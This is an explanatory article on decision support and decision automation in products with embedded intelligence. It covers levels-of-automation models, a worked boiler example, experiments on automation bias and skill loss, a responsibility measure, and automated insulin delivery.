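# Decision Support and Decision Automation in Products with Embedded Intelligence

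## What it means for a product to advise and for a product to decide

Embedded intelligence is the capacity to sense, compute and sometimes act that a manufacturer builds into a physical product or supplies to it over a network. A bathroom scale that sends a weight to a phone has a little of it, and a car that brakes before its driver has seen the obstacle has much more. The parts are now common: a sensor, a small processor, often a radio link to the manufacturer's servers and, in some products, an actuator, which is a motor, valve or heater that the software controls to change something in the world.

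In decision support, a product uses its sensor readings to inform a person or recommend an action, and the person chooses and carries out the action. In decision automation, the product chooses and carries out the action itself, whether or not anyone can stop it. An insulin pump can display a suggested dose or deliver one. A car can beep when it reaches the speed limit or prevent the driver from exceeding it. The choice between these designs affects safety and who is responsible when something goes wrong. The boundary between them is less clear than the definitions suggest, and engineers have drawn it in different places since the 1970s.

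### The intelligent product

One attempt came from logistics. In 2002 Wong, McFarlane and colleagues, in *The Intelligent Product Driven Supply Chain*, described what they called an intelligent product. They worked at the Cambridge branch of the Auto-ID Centre, a research programme that wanted to put a cheap radio tag on manufactured goods and tie each tag to a record on the internet. An intelligent product, on their definition, has some or all of five characteristics:

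1. It has a unique identity.
2. It can communicate effectively with its surroundings.
3. It can store data about itself.
4. It has a language for displaying its features and production requirements.
5. It can take part in, or make, decisions that bear on its own fate.

Their example is a jar of spaghetti sauce that carries a tag. A reader picks up the tag's number, which leads to a database entry, and a software agent (a program that can reason and react independently) acts on the jar's behalf. The jar itself computes nothing, so intelligence in this sense can be almost entirely outside the object.

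Wong and colleagues then divided such products into two levels. Level 1 is information-oriented and covers the first three characteristics. The product reports what it is, what it contains and where it is, so that a shop can trace a bad batch or a haulier can prove a delivery. Level 2 is decision-oriented and covers all five. Examples of Level 2 include a fridge that re-orders food as it runs low or nears its date, and goods that reroute the truck carrying them after a delay. They expected Level 1 to bring benefits within two to five years and Level 2 within five to ten.

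The two levels don't quite match decision support and decision automation. The fifth characteristic is taking part in a decision or making one, so Level 2 includes both. A fridge that puts milk on a shopping list for its owner to approve is at Level 2 because it takes part in a decision, and a fridge that places the order itself is also at Level 2 because it makes one.

Twenty-three years later, Wong, McFarlane and colleagues (2025) judged in *Intelligent Product 3.0* that Level 2 had seen "limited development to date". They were describing their own research tradition, which studies tagged goods moving through factories, warehouses and shops and has mostly treated products as carriers of data. The judgement would be wrong for manufactured goods in general, since pumps dose patients and cars brake without human approval, and the paper's own table of product types includes thermostats, self-navigating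 drones and industrial robots among the things that can act physically. It also depends on a demanding definition of Level 2, which requires products to adapt and negotiate with one another without a central server, so a thermostat that follows built-in rules does not qualify. The judgement may also call for some caution because four of the five authors list a company, RedBite Solutions, as an affiliation, and the paper argues for a new generation of products to fill the gap it describes.

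### Four stages and ten levels

Human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, makes finer distinctions, starting from a broad definition of automation. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, defined automation in its 2003 human factors design standard as a device's independent performance of a function that a person used to carry out. A thermometer that records the temperature every hour qualifies, because people once wrote the readings down. Advice and action can both be automation under this definition, so the useful question is which function the machine has taken over.

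Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, distinguished four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. A designer can automate each stage to a different level, from fully manual to fully automatic. A parking camera automates the first stage and leaves the other three to the driver. Once the driver has pressed the pedal, anti-lock brakes automate all four.

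The best-known scale of levels is older. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how a human operator and a computer could share the work of a remotely controlled undersea vehicle, and they ranked the possible divisions of labour from 1 to 10. Most later writers use the wording that Parasuraman and his co-authors gave the list in 2000, which comes to this:

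1. The computer gives no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer sets out all the options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts and always tells the person afterwards.
8. The computer acts and tells the person only on request.
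9. The computer acts and tells the person only if its own program calls for it.
10. The computer acts and takes no account of the person.

The steps between levels are uneven. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options reach the person, while levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the product tells the person afterward. The list also omits gathering and analyzing information, which is all that many products do, but the four stages include both.

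### Six designs for one boiler

Suppose a gas boiler in a house has a sensor in its flue, the pipe that carries exhaust gas outside. One night the sensor's reading rises in a way that suggests a blockage, which could push carbon monoxide back into the house. The manufacturer could have designed the boiler to respond in any of six ways.

| What the boiler does | Furthest stage automated | Level | If the householder does nothing |
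|---|---|---|---|
| Logs the fault for the next service visit | Gathering information | 1 | It keeps running |
| Sounds a warning | Analysing information | 1 | It keeps running |
| Recommends a shutdown | Selecting an action | 4 | It keeps running |
| Asks permission to shut down | Carrying out, after approval | 5 | It keeps running |
| Shuts down unless vetoed within a minute | Carrying out | 6 | It shuts down |
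| Shuts down, then reports | Carrying out | 7 | It shuts down |

The ten levels put logging a reading and sounding a warning at the same level, although without the warning the family may not wake up. The stages separate the two because only the warning requires the software to compare the reading with a threshold and classify it as a fault.

Where support ends depends on the criterion used. If the criterion is who selects the action, support ends with the warning, because a boiler that recommends a shutdown has already picked the action and the householder can only agree or refuse. If it is who carries out the action, a recommendation still counts as support, and the line falls just before the request for permission. The last column of the table suggests a third place for the line, between the request for permission and the veto. If the householder does nothing, the boiler keeps running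 at every stage up to and including the request for permission, but turns off from the veto stage onward.

The definitions of decision support and decision automation classify every design except one in which the product asks permission to act, where the person makes the choice and the product carries it out. This design belongs with decision support because the product acts only if the person agrees. Tapping a screen to close a valve is much the same decision as walking to the valve and closing it by hand.

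The recommendation counts as support by definition, but it is a hard case because the householder has little to weigh it against. She cannot see into the flue, owns no second instrument and probably knows little about combustion. If nearly everybody in her position obeys, the boiler in effect selects the action, only more slowly. If the boiler has raised false alarms all winter, she may ignore it and be left to choose without useful advice. A heating engineer who can check the same message with a gas analyser gets real support from it. Only experiments can show how people treat machine advice, since the design doesn't determine it.

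How much control "act unless vetoed" leaves the householder depends on how long she has to object. If she has one minute at three in the morning, the family is asleep, and the design is effectively the same as one that shuts down and reports. If she gets a message on her phone and has twelve hours to respond, it comes close to asking permission. Both versions are level 6. The stakes also matter. A needless shutdown means a cold night and perhaps a frozen pipe, while a boiler that wrongly keeps running could kill someone, so there is a good case for treating silence as consent here. The same arrangement could be reckless for a pump that would inject a drug unless somebody objected.

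A veto is one form of override, which is a user's ability to cancel or replace the product's action while it still matters. The final boiler design has no veto, but a restart button may still be an adequate override because ten minutes without heating rarely hurts anyone. A designer might disable the button while the flue is blocked. The FAA's standard makes manual override a minimum requirement for automated systems because the user is ultimately responsible for the task and automation can fail.

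The veto also makes the householder a supervisor, who does not choose each action but watches the system and is expected to step in. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described jobs of this kind as combining very high responsibility with very little to do. Those operators supervised during shifts at work, whereas the householder is responsible for supervising her boiler even while she is asleep.

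### Shneiderman's objection to a single scale

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, rejected the single scale from human control to computer automation. He argued that it leads designers to believe that more of one must mean less of the other. He proposed separate axes for human control and automation, so that a product can score high on both.

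His everyday examples are persuasive. A resident sets a thermostat, hears the heating come on, and leaves the device to hold the temperature. A dishwasher runs on timers and sensors after its owner picks a programme, but the owner can still stop it to add a plate. Lifts do nearly everything automatically, but passengers choose the floor and firefighters have override controls.

He worked the idea out most fully for the pumps that supply pain medication to hospital patients, with four designs:

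- A plain drip delivers a fixed amount, with little automation and little control.
- A more automated pump varies the dose with the time of day, the patient's activity and readings from body sensors. The patient has hardly any say, and the sensors, as Shneiderman points out, do not measure felt pain.
- A pump with a trigger lets the patient call for each dose. An interlock guards against overdose, typically by blocking further doses for 6 to 10 minutes and capping the total over 1 to 4 hours.
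- The design he favours keeps the trigger and adds sensors and machine learning to choose a suitable dose and prevent overdosing. Patients get explanations of the limits, and a hospital control centre watches over hundreds of pumps.

That last pump is hard to place on a scale from 1 to 10 because the patient starts the action, the software sets its size, and the patient cannot exceed the limit. This seems a fair objection to using a single scale, although Shneiderman proposes the pump only as a design and reports no trial of it.

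The objection proves less than it first appears to, because "control" covers several decisions in these examples. The thermostat's owner has full control of the target temperature but no part in deciding when the burner fires. The device therefore sits near the top of the ten levels for firing the burner, but not for choosing the temperature. Arguably, Shneiderman has shown that a level means little until somebody says which decision it describes.

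Shneiderman is also a little hard on the four stages, which he reads as implying that full automation is the goal. Parasuraman and colleagues presented their model as a way to decide which functions to automate and how far, with the effect on human performance as the main criterion, and they warned that automation changes what people do and can place new demands on them. Sheridan wrote in 2000, in a remark that Shneiderman quotes, that readers had taken the ten levels "more seriously than were expected". Shneiderman's two axes have a weakness too, because objective measures of control and autonomy still need developing, as he acknowledges, so whoever draws the chart has to judge what counts as "high" on either axis.

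### What is different about a physical product

Shneiderman accepts that a high degree of human control is not always possible. Airbags, anti-lock brakes, pacemakers and implanted defibrillators leave no time for a person to intervene, so he asks for extremely careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use to compensate. He contrasts these life-critical devices with software that advises doctors, lawyers or investors, who may have time to reflect on a recommendation and consult a colleague. The FAA's standard makes the same concession in its rule on overrides, under which automation should not block a user's action without providing a way round the block, unless the user has too little time to decide. A product that acts physically within a fraction of a second falls under that exception almost by its nature. Its user can perhaps switch the feature off beforehand, but cannot override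 it once the event has begun.

Speed also means that somebody has to settle the response in advance. Engineers chose the boiler's threshold long before the night in question, for houses they would never see. Saying that the boiler "selects" a shutdown is therefore shorthand, because engineers did much of the selecting when they designed it. Wong and colleagues similarly describe today's connected devices as largely dependent on predefined rules. Nobody in the house can overrule the threshold, even if the flue is clear and the sensor is dirty. But a manufacturer can test a fixed rule thousands of times before selling the boiler, which it can't do with a householder's judgement at three in the morning.

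Users also differ in how much training they get. The FAA's standard has a section on training and calls for procedures that match the user's expertise, which is reasonable for pilots and air traffic controllers. The buyer of a boiler gets a leaflet, and her tenants and guests get nothing. A design that depends on a well-informed supervisor may therefore work in a control room but fail in a kitchen, even if the hardware and software are identical.

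Behaviour that is largely fixed when a product is sold may still change later. Wong and colleagues left products without a network connection out of their 2025 classification, reasoning that such products are becoming uncommon as buyers and businesses come to expect remote updates and monitoring. Remote updates let the maker alter a product already in somebody's home, within the limits of its hardware. For example, if a boiler's hardware lets its software operate the gas valve, an update can change the boiler overnight from recommending a shutdown to performing one, while its appearance and printed instructions stay the same. Without that control over the valve, the boiler can only advise, however its software is updated.

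### Three questions for every case

Asking plainer questions about a product works better than using these schemes, because none of them fits every product and a label such as "level 6" can omit the most important facts.

The user, the product or the designers who wrote its rules may select the action, or several of them may share the choice. For example, a patient may squeeze the trigger while software sets the dose.

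Showing that someone can stop a product's action requires naming the person, stating how many seconds or hours they have, and giving some reason to think they would notice the action, understand it and have the means to intervene before the harm was done.

People ask less often who set the goal, perhaps because the answer looks obvious when the owner turns the dial. In a presentation on product intelligence, McFarlane (2015) described a pack of soup and a microwave oven. The pack's recipe calls for heating to 70 °C and cooling for a minute, and the oven's instructions become three minutes at 800 watts with the plate turning once every four seconds. The oven selects the action and the person in the kitchen can open the door at any moment, but the 70 °C target came from whoever wrote the recipe, presumably the soup company. This hardly matters with soup, because the company and the cook both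 want it hot. But a power company that can adjust a home thermostat may want the house a few degrees warmer or cooler than its owner would choose.

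## Experiments that compare advice with automatic action

Sarter and Schroeder (2001) compared informing people with telling them what to do. In a flight simulator, 27 commercial pilots flew 20 approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. Ice can build up on the wings or on the tailplane, and the right response depends on which. Nine pilots flew without any aid. Nine had a status display, which showed the kind of icing. The other nine had a command display, which also recommended a response.

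Both displays helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, both groups handled the ice worse than pilots who had no display, and performance dropped further with the command display. Wrong information was also more harmful in unfamiliar icing conditions. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, attributed the harm mainly to pilots who followed the display even though they could feel the aircraft moving in a way that contradicted it. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that, unless a display is perfectly reliable, a status display may be the safer choice in high-risk work.

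Neither display could move the controls, so the experiment compares two forms of decision support. Much of the research on "levels of automation" does the same, so it is important to check whether each experiment compares forms of advice or compares advice with automatic action.

### Following wrong advice

The pilots' mistake is an example of automation bias, which means following a system's wrong advice (a commission error) or missing a problem because the system did not report it. A related problem is complacency, in which a person whose automation has always worked stops monitoring it properly. Either can accompany a loss of situation awareness, in which people no longer know what state the process is in or what the automation is doing.

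Manzey and colleagues studied these effects with a simulation of the life-support system in a remote space capsule. The system normally keeps the oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within range on its own. When one of nine possible faults occurs, an alarm lights up. The operator must then work out the cause, send the right repair order and control the affected subsystem by hand during the 60-second repair.

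In the first experiment, 56 engineering students, divided into four groups of 14, practised the task one day and worked on it the next. One group had no aid. A second had an informing aid, which diagnosed the fault. A third had a recommending aid, which also listed actions for the student to carry out. The fourth had an acting aid, which showed the diagnosis and the list, then carried out the actions itself once the student confirmed.

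All the students worked by hand in the first and last of five 40-minute blocks. In the middle three, those assigned an aid had it available. Each block contained six faults, and the fourth had an extra one that the aid diagnosed wrongly. The experimenters had told the students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and had warned them to check its diagnoses before sending a repair.

| Aid | Average time to identify a fault | Average time oxygen was out of range | Students who followed the wrong diagnosis |
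|---|---|---|---|
| Informing | 28.3 s | 142.5 s | 6 of 14 |
| Recommending | 28.5 s | 137.6 s | 7 of 14 |
| Acting | 20.9 s | 103.1 s | 5 of 14 |

All three aids raised correct diagnoses to about 100%, compared with 91% for the group working by hand. While it worked, the acting aid gave the best results, both in controlling the oxygen and in identifying faults. The first advantage is expected because the aid controlled the oxygen for the student. The second is surprising because all three aids displayed the same diagnosis, but students with the acting aid apparently accepted the diagnosis sooner. They also skipped more of the checks when a fault was hard to verify, meaning that they had to operate the system and watch how it responded.

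The last column of the table shows worse results for all three designs. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed its wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 without one diagnosed the same fault correctly. The differences between the aids were not statistically significant, though groups of 14 are too small to rule out a moderate difference. Still, the results don't show the additional harm that Sarter and Schroeder found for recommendations. One possible reason is that a diagnosis in the capsule leads almost directly to a repair order, so even the informing aid nearly told students what to do, whereas a pilot who knows that the tailplane has iced up still has to work out how to respond.

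Surprisingly, only 7 of the 18 students who went wrong had left out part of the check. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was false, but still sent the wrong repair. Students who caught the mistake spent noticeably longer on each reading when the numbers didn't fit, while those who missed it spent no longer than usual.

A second experiment, with 88 students and only the acting aid, looked into this. The experimenters stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the student had just seen. Of the eleven students who had accepted it, six had not checked everything. Of the five who had, four could not correctly report what they had looked at, and three of those four remembered a normal nitrogen flow when the actual flow was much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid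 and followed it anyway. This is a problem for any design that relies on the user checking before approval, because a log of the screens a person opened does not prove that they took in what was on them.

Half of the 88 students had seen the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Two of these 44 followed the later wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen the aid fail before. The early failure also reduced the students' trust, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but they kept checking almost everything even after that. This suggests that control room operators should experience the aid's failures during training. The finding is harder to apply to a household product, because its owner may not see it fail until a time when the failure matters.

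### Losing the skill to take over

Besides giving a wrong diagnosis, an aid can fail by becoming unavailable, which leaves a person to do its work. When the capsule students returned to manual control in the last block, those who had used the informing or recommending aid kept the oxygen in range better than they had in the first block, presumably because of practice. Those who had used the acting aid did slightly worse than they had in the first block. The effect was weak, and Manzey and colleagues pooled the informing and recommending groups to test it. It was also limited to the manual skill that the acting aid had taken over, since all three groups had become quicker at diagnosing faults.

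Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial operators, had described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a task because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator to do whatever they could not automate. The operator is supposed to take over when something unusual goes wrong, which takes more skill than routine work, but the better the automation works, the less daily practice the operator gets to maintain that skill.

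### Combining 18 experiments

Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) combined 18 experiments to see whether these drawbacks grow as a machine takes over more of a task. They ordered the systems within each experiment by degree of automation (DOA), counting a later stage, or a higher level within a stage, as more automation. They tested the prediction that more automation should improve performance while it works and make things worse when it fails, which has become known as the lumberjack effect. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues explain that the name comes from the saying that the higher trees are, the harder they fall.

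A standard meta-analysis averages effect sizes, but few of the experiments reported them, so Onnasch and her colleagues used rankings instead. Within each experiment, they ranked the systems by how automated they were and by their results, treating two systems as tied if the difference between their results was not statistically significant. They then used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings agreed.

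Tau is based on a score for every pair of systems, which is +1 if the more automated system did better, −1 if it did worse and 0 if the two tied. In its simplest version, tau is the total of these scores divided by the number of pairs, and it runs from +1 (the rankings agree completely) to −1 (one is the reverse of the other). In the capsule experiment, once the aids were gone, the informing and recommending groups tied and the acting group did worse than both, so the three pairs score 0, −1 and −1, for a total of −2. A common correction for ties divides this total by √(3 × 2) rather than by 3, which gives −0.82, the value that the meta-analysis lists for this experiment.

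Averaged over the experiments that measured each outcome, the results were:

- **Routine performance:** +0.51, from 16 experiments.
- **Performance after a breakdown:** −0.34, from nine experiments, of which five were negative.
- **Situation awareness:** −0.29, from 11 experiments, only just significant.
- **Workload as users rated it:** −0.24, from 12 experiments, just short of significance.

The direction of the results fits the lumberjack effect, and the benefit is better established than the harm. These numbers don't measure the size of either, because a ranking treats all significant differences alike, whether trivial or disastrous. Small experiments seldom reach significance, so they tend to produce ties, and every experiment counts equally regardless of how many people took part.

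The most quoted finding came from a further analysis of six experiments that compared a system that only analysed information with one that helped to select an action. In this analysis, the correlation between degree of automation and routine performance rose to +0.68, and the correlation between degree of automation and performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. Onnasch and her colleagues took this as evidence of a critical boundary between analysing information and selecting an action. They suggested that people stay aware of the situation when they choose an action themselves, just as they remember a word better when they have to come up with it themselves.

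The −0.90 is large but based on very little data. Only two of the six experiments appear to have any breakdown data: the capsule experiment, at −0.82, and a 2011 experiment by the same three researchers, at −1. Their average is −0.91. The routine figure is also slightly off, since the six values listed average +0.74. The capsule result does not support a boundary at that point, because its −0.82 comes from a tie between informing and recommending, followed by a drop for the aid that acted. Only the 2011 experiment remains, and one experiment is not enough to establish a boundary anywhere.

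The experiments on wrong advice provide better evidence for the boundary. Besides the icing study, Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) on military command decisions, in which wrong advice reduced accuracy most when the aid recommended a single best option.

The boundary, if it is real, lies between informing and recommending. Both are decision support, like the boiler's warning and its recommendation to shut down. The best-known result of the 2014 analysis therefore cannot be cited as evidence that advice is safer than automatic action, because it does not compare the two.

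### Recommending against acting

Few experiments directly compare decision support with decision automation. Even the acting aid in the capsule counts as decision support, because it acted only after the student confirmed.

Lorenz and colleagues (2002), whose work Manzey and colleagues also describe, came closer by comparing, on much the same task, an aid that recommended actions with one that carried them out unless the operator vetoed them. After a complete failure of the automation, the people who had used the vetoable aid did better, which is the opposite of the lumberjack prediction. They had also spent more time checking the aid's diagnoses, probably because the veto period had a fixed length. Approving a repair quickly didn't speed it up, so they lost nothing by using the time to check. Strong practice effects also make the result harder to interpret.

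By contrast, an experiment on weapon release favored leaving the final decision to the pilot. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer either found and identified the target and left the pilot to release the weapon, or did all three. People responded faster on a monitoring task when they kept the final decision than under full automation. The researchers recommended, based on performance alone, that pilots keep control over release.

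The two experiments measured different things, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but they don't support a general rule. The Lorenz result suggests that the details of a design matter at least as much as whether it is called advice or automation. A request for permission gives people a reason to approve quickly, which a veto window avoids if it is long enough to use and the person is watching.

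Designers may also be able to reduce the harm from failures without lowering the degree of automation. Teaching slides from NASA state that transparency, meaning that people can see what the automation is doing and why, can reduce the problems caused by its failures. This is plausible, though Onnasch and her colleagues found no effect of display design across their 18 experiments and thought they had too little data to rule one out.

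### Whether the results carry over to professionals

Most of the people in these experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators in complex process control, made this their main objection in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018). They pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. One of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise.

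On their own, the four experiments show no consistent pattern. The correlation between automation and routine performance was −0.82 in one military study, zero in the other military study and in the study of air traffic controllers, and +1 for the pilots in the icing simulator. Jamieson and Skraaning added their own study of licensed nuclear operators, in which more automation made no difference to routine performance but improved situation awareness. They accepted that the predictions may hold for simple work, but they saw almost no evidence for them in complex work and doubted that refining the levels of automation would help.

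They also reported that practitioners had tried the levels and dropped them. According to an FAA working group, several airlines based policies on a simple scale of automation levels, then found that pilots combine autopilot, autothrottle and other functions in ways that fit no such scale. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, nobody said yes when a speaker asked whether anyone found the concept useful.

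David Kaber, whose paper they were answering, had conceded that the experimental results were inconsistent. By Jamieson and Skraaning's account, he defended the levels as handy and as the best that researchers could offer designers until somebody produced a replacement. He proposed more detail as the remedy. In Kaber (2019), *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, the levels serve mainly as a tool for sketching who could do what early in design, and other methods take over as engineers build prototypes and watch people use them. This claim is more modest, and easier to defend, than the claim that the levels predict how operators will perform. Thomas Sheridan, who had helped to invent the ten levels, was more pessimistic than either side. In a comment quoted in EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework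 in automated vehicles*, he wrote that a science of dividing work between people and machines "may be an unachievable objective".

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the lumberjack effect directly in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Expert operators performed realistic tasks in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator, while a computerised system guided them through procedures at different degrees of automation. The results did not support the effect.

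Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. Their most damaging point concerns what failed. In the simulator it was a valve in the plant, while the computerised procedures that were helping the crew went on working. The lumberjack effect is about the helper failing. They also objected that:

- the study had no measure of routine performance;
- its measure of situation awareness recorded whether operators knew which readings were important, and not whether they knew the current values;
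- eight crews per condition may have been too few to detect a difference;
- the operators' own ratings of feeling "out of the loop" did follow the predicted pattern.

In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism and kept their sceptical conclusion. The debate was still going in 2024, but had shifted to what should count as an automation failure.

The objection about the valve seems right and weakens the nuclear study considerably, but the evidence is still missing. Of the four earlier experiments that didn't use students, only the one with air traffic controllers appears to have measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no effect of the degree of automation. The sceptics' case on wrong advice is weaker than their figures suggest, because the +1 for the icing study covers only the approaches on which the displays were right. It leaves out the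 study's main finding, that real pilots did worse with wrong commands than with wrong information.

### Measuring how much a person contributes

If nearly every householder obeys the boiler that recommends a shutdown, it is unclear who selects the action. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) offer a way to quantify a person's causal contribution to an outcome. They call this contribution responsibility, which is separate from legal or moral blame.

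Let X be what the person does and Y what the machine indicates. The measure is

Responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. H(X) is the uncertainty about what the person will do before anyone knows the machine's output, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once they know it. If the output settles what the person does, nothing remains and responsibility is 0. If the person acts independently of the machine, knowing its output doesn't help and responsibility is 1.

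Suppose an alarm sounds on half of all occasions, and its user usually shuts a valve when it sounds and leaves the valve open when it doesn't, with exceptions in either direction. H(X) is then 1 bit. If she makes an exception one time in ten, her responsibility is 0.47, which may seem high. If she makes an exception one time in a hundred, it falls to 0.08. By this measure, a recommendation that everyone obeys leaves the user with no more responsibility than automatic action does.

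The measure records whether people depart from the machine, but not whether they are right to. Somebody who ignores an excellent alarm and tosses a coin scores 1, while somebody who checks every alarm carefully and agrees because it is always correct scores 0.

Douer and Meyer ran two laboratory experiments in which people sorted signals from noise with help from an automatic classifier. The person and the classifier each had imperfect evidence, and the experimenters varied how good the classifier was. A rational user should need less evidence of her own to declare a signal after an alarm and more when there is no alarm, and this adjustment should be larger the more reliable the classifier is. The model based on this rational user predicted both how much people contributed and how much they thought they had contributed.

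In one situation, when people were poor at the task and the machine was much better, they relied on it too little and took on more responsibility than was good for the result. This is the reverse of automation bias, and it means that adding a person can make a reliable system less accurate. Douer and Meyer also concluded that when a machine far outperforms its users, a person may have a major formal role and still contribute very little.

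### When advice produces more errors than automatic action

People can therefore fail by letting a machine's errors through or by overruling it when it is right. Which design produces fewer errors depends on how often the machine is wrong. The following example uses invented numbers.

Suppose a product makes 10,000 decisions. In the advisory version, a well-informed user considers each recommendation. She catches 80% of the product's errors but makes a mistake in 3% of the cases it had right. In the automatic version, a supervisor watches the product act. He catches only 10% of its errors and adds none, because he rarely intervenes.

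| Machine is wrong in | Errors with advice | Errors with automatic action |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of cases | 20 missed + 297 added = 317 | 90 |
| 10% of cases | 200 missed + 270 added = 470 | 900 |

With the more reliable machine, the user is better than the supervisor at catching errors but still ends up with more than three times as many errors as the supervisor, nearly all of which she makes herself. Her checking is worthwhile when the machine is less reliable.

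Let p be the share of cases in which the machine is wrong. Advice produces errors in 0.2p + 0.03(1 − p) of all cases, and automatic action produces them in 0.9p. The two rates are equal when p = 0.03/0.73, or about 4.1%. Automatic action produces fewer errors when p is below this value, and advice produces fewer when p is above it.

The break-even rate depends heavily on the assumptions. In the capsule experiment, half of the students with the recommending aid followed its wrong diagnosis. If the user in the example also caught only 50% of the machine's errors, break-even would rise to 7%. Her catch rate would probably fall as the machine improved, because people who have never seen an aid fail are worse at noticing when it does. If she overruled correct recommendations in 0.5% of cases rather than 3%, break-even would drop to 0.7%.

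Counting errors also treats them all as equally harmful. Suppose an uncaught machine error is ten times as harmful as a mistake the user adds. At a machine error rate of 1%, advice then causes 200 + 297 = 497 units of harm and automatic action causes 900, so the advisory version is now better. The break-even error rate falls to about 0.4%. It would rise if the mistakes the user adds were more harmful, as they might be if she kept overruling correct warnings about a blocked flue.

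## Insulin delivery, from dose calculators to pumps that set the dose

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that moves glucose out of the blood, so they have to decide several times a day how much to take. The two possible errors do very different harm. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over years. A complete interruption is more urgent because it can lead to ketoacidosis, in which the blood becomes dangerously acidic. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, or low glucose, which can bring confusion, seizures and occasionally death within hours.

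A healthy pancreas releases a little insulin all the time and more after a meal. Treatment imitates this with a background supply, called basal insulin, and larger single doses, called boluses, which cover a meal or correct a high reading. Many patients wear a pump, which delivers insulin under the skin, and a continuous glucose monitor, a sensor that sends a reading every few minutes. The usual measure of success is time in range, the share of the day when glucose is between 3.9 and 10 mmol/L (70 to 180 mg/dL).

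### The calculator's sum

A dose calculator, in a pump or a phone app, needs personal settings for how much carbohydrate one unit of insulin covers, how far one unit lowers glucose, and what glucose level to aim for. Suppose one unit covers 10 g of carbohydrate for a particular woman or lowers her glucose by 2 mmol/L, and her target is 6 mmol/L. She is about to eat 60 g of carbohydrate, her glucose is 12 mmol/L, and 1 unit from an earlier dose is still active.

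- Meal: 60 ÷ 10 = 6 units
- Correction: (12 − 6) ÷ 2 = 3 units
- Insulin still active: −1 unit
- Recommended dose: 8 units

If she did the sum in her head and forgot the active unit, she would take 9 units and her glucose would fall to about 4 mmol/L, just inside the range. If 2 units were active and she forgot both, it would fall to about 2, which is dangerously low. The calculator prevents that mistake, but it cannot check whether the meal contains 60 g of carbohydrate. If it contains only 40 g, the recommended 8 units are 2 too many, and her glucose again falls to about 2.

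This is decision support because nothing happens until she accepts the dose. But the inputs largely determine the dose she is offered. She estimated the meal, the glucose reading of 12 came from a sensor or a finger-prick test, and she and her clinic agreed on the settings months ago.

### Handing over the decision in parts

*Fully closed-loop systems* (Lal, Braune and colleagues, 2026) describes the progress of automation by what the wearer still has to do. The table takes the same approach, with alarms and calculators added at the start.

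| Design | What the product does | What the wearer still does |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose alarm | Warns of high or low glucose | Chooses and gives every dose |
| Dose calculator | Recommends a dose | Estimates the meal and accepts or changes the dose |
| Automatic suspension | Stops basal insulin when it predicts a low | Manages high glucose, meals and exercise |
| Hybrid closed loop | Raises and lowers basal insulin, and often gives corrections | Announces meals and exercise |
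| Loop without meal announcements | Also gives enough insulin for meals | Manages exercise, illness and faulty equipment |
| Fully closed loop | Copes with meals, exercise and illness | Deals with equipment every few days |

Decision automation starts with automatic suspension, which can only withhold insulin. If the pump suspends delivery because of a wrong glucose prediction, the wearer's glucose runs high for a while. Software that adds insulin because of a wrong prediction can cause low blood glucose, so automating that decision is a bigger step, even though both designs act without the wearer's approval.

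A hybrid closed loop combines support and automation. DBLG2, a phone app from the French company Diabeloop, changes basal insulin and gives corrections by itself. When the wearer announces a meal, the app only recommends a dose, which the wearer must review and confirm, according to clearance documents from the FDA (2025), the US regulator of medical devices. Wearers of the iLet pump also announce meals, describing each as small, medium or large, but they do not approve the dose. The FDA says the pump's software "independently determines and commands" it.

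"Fully closed loop" has no agreed definition. As Lal and colleagues explain, some people use the term for any system that works without meal announcements, others for one that needs no input at all, and others only for one that has no human involvement, even in oversight. In October 2026, Isaacs presented in *Diabetes Dialogue* a consensus framework from the charity Breakthrough T1D that sets a standard for such systems without prescribing a technology. Until manufacturers adopt a common definition, it is safer to ask which announcements a product still needs.

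### Inside the control loop

A closed loop repeats the same steps all day. In DBLG2 this happens every five minutes, or 288 times a day:

1. The sensor sends a glucose reading to the phone.
2. The software predicts the wearer's glucose up to five hours ahead, taking account of any meals and exercise she has announced.
3. It calculates the insulin that should bring glucose towards the target, which is 110 mg/dL (6.1 mmol/L) unless somebody changes it.
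4. It applies safety limits. If it predicts a low within fifteen minutes, for example, it cuts the insulin.
5. The pump delivers the result, and the next reading shows how well the prediction held up.

Any such loop must also account for insulin it has already given. Injected insulin acts slowly, so glucose may still be high an hour after an adequate dose, and software that used only the latest reading would keep adding more.

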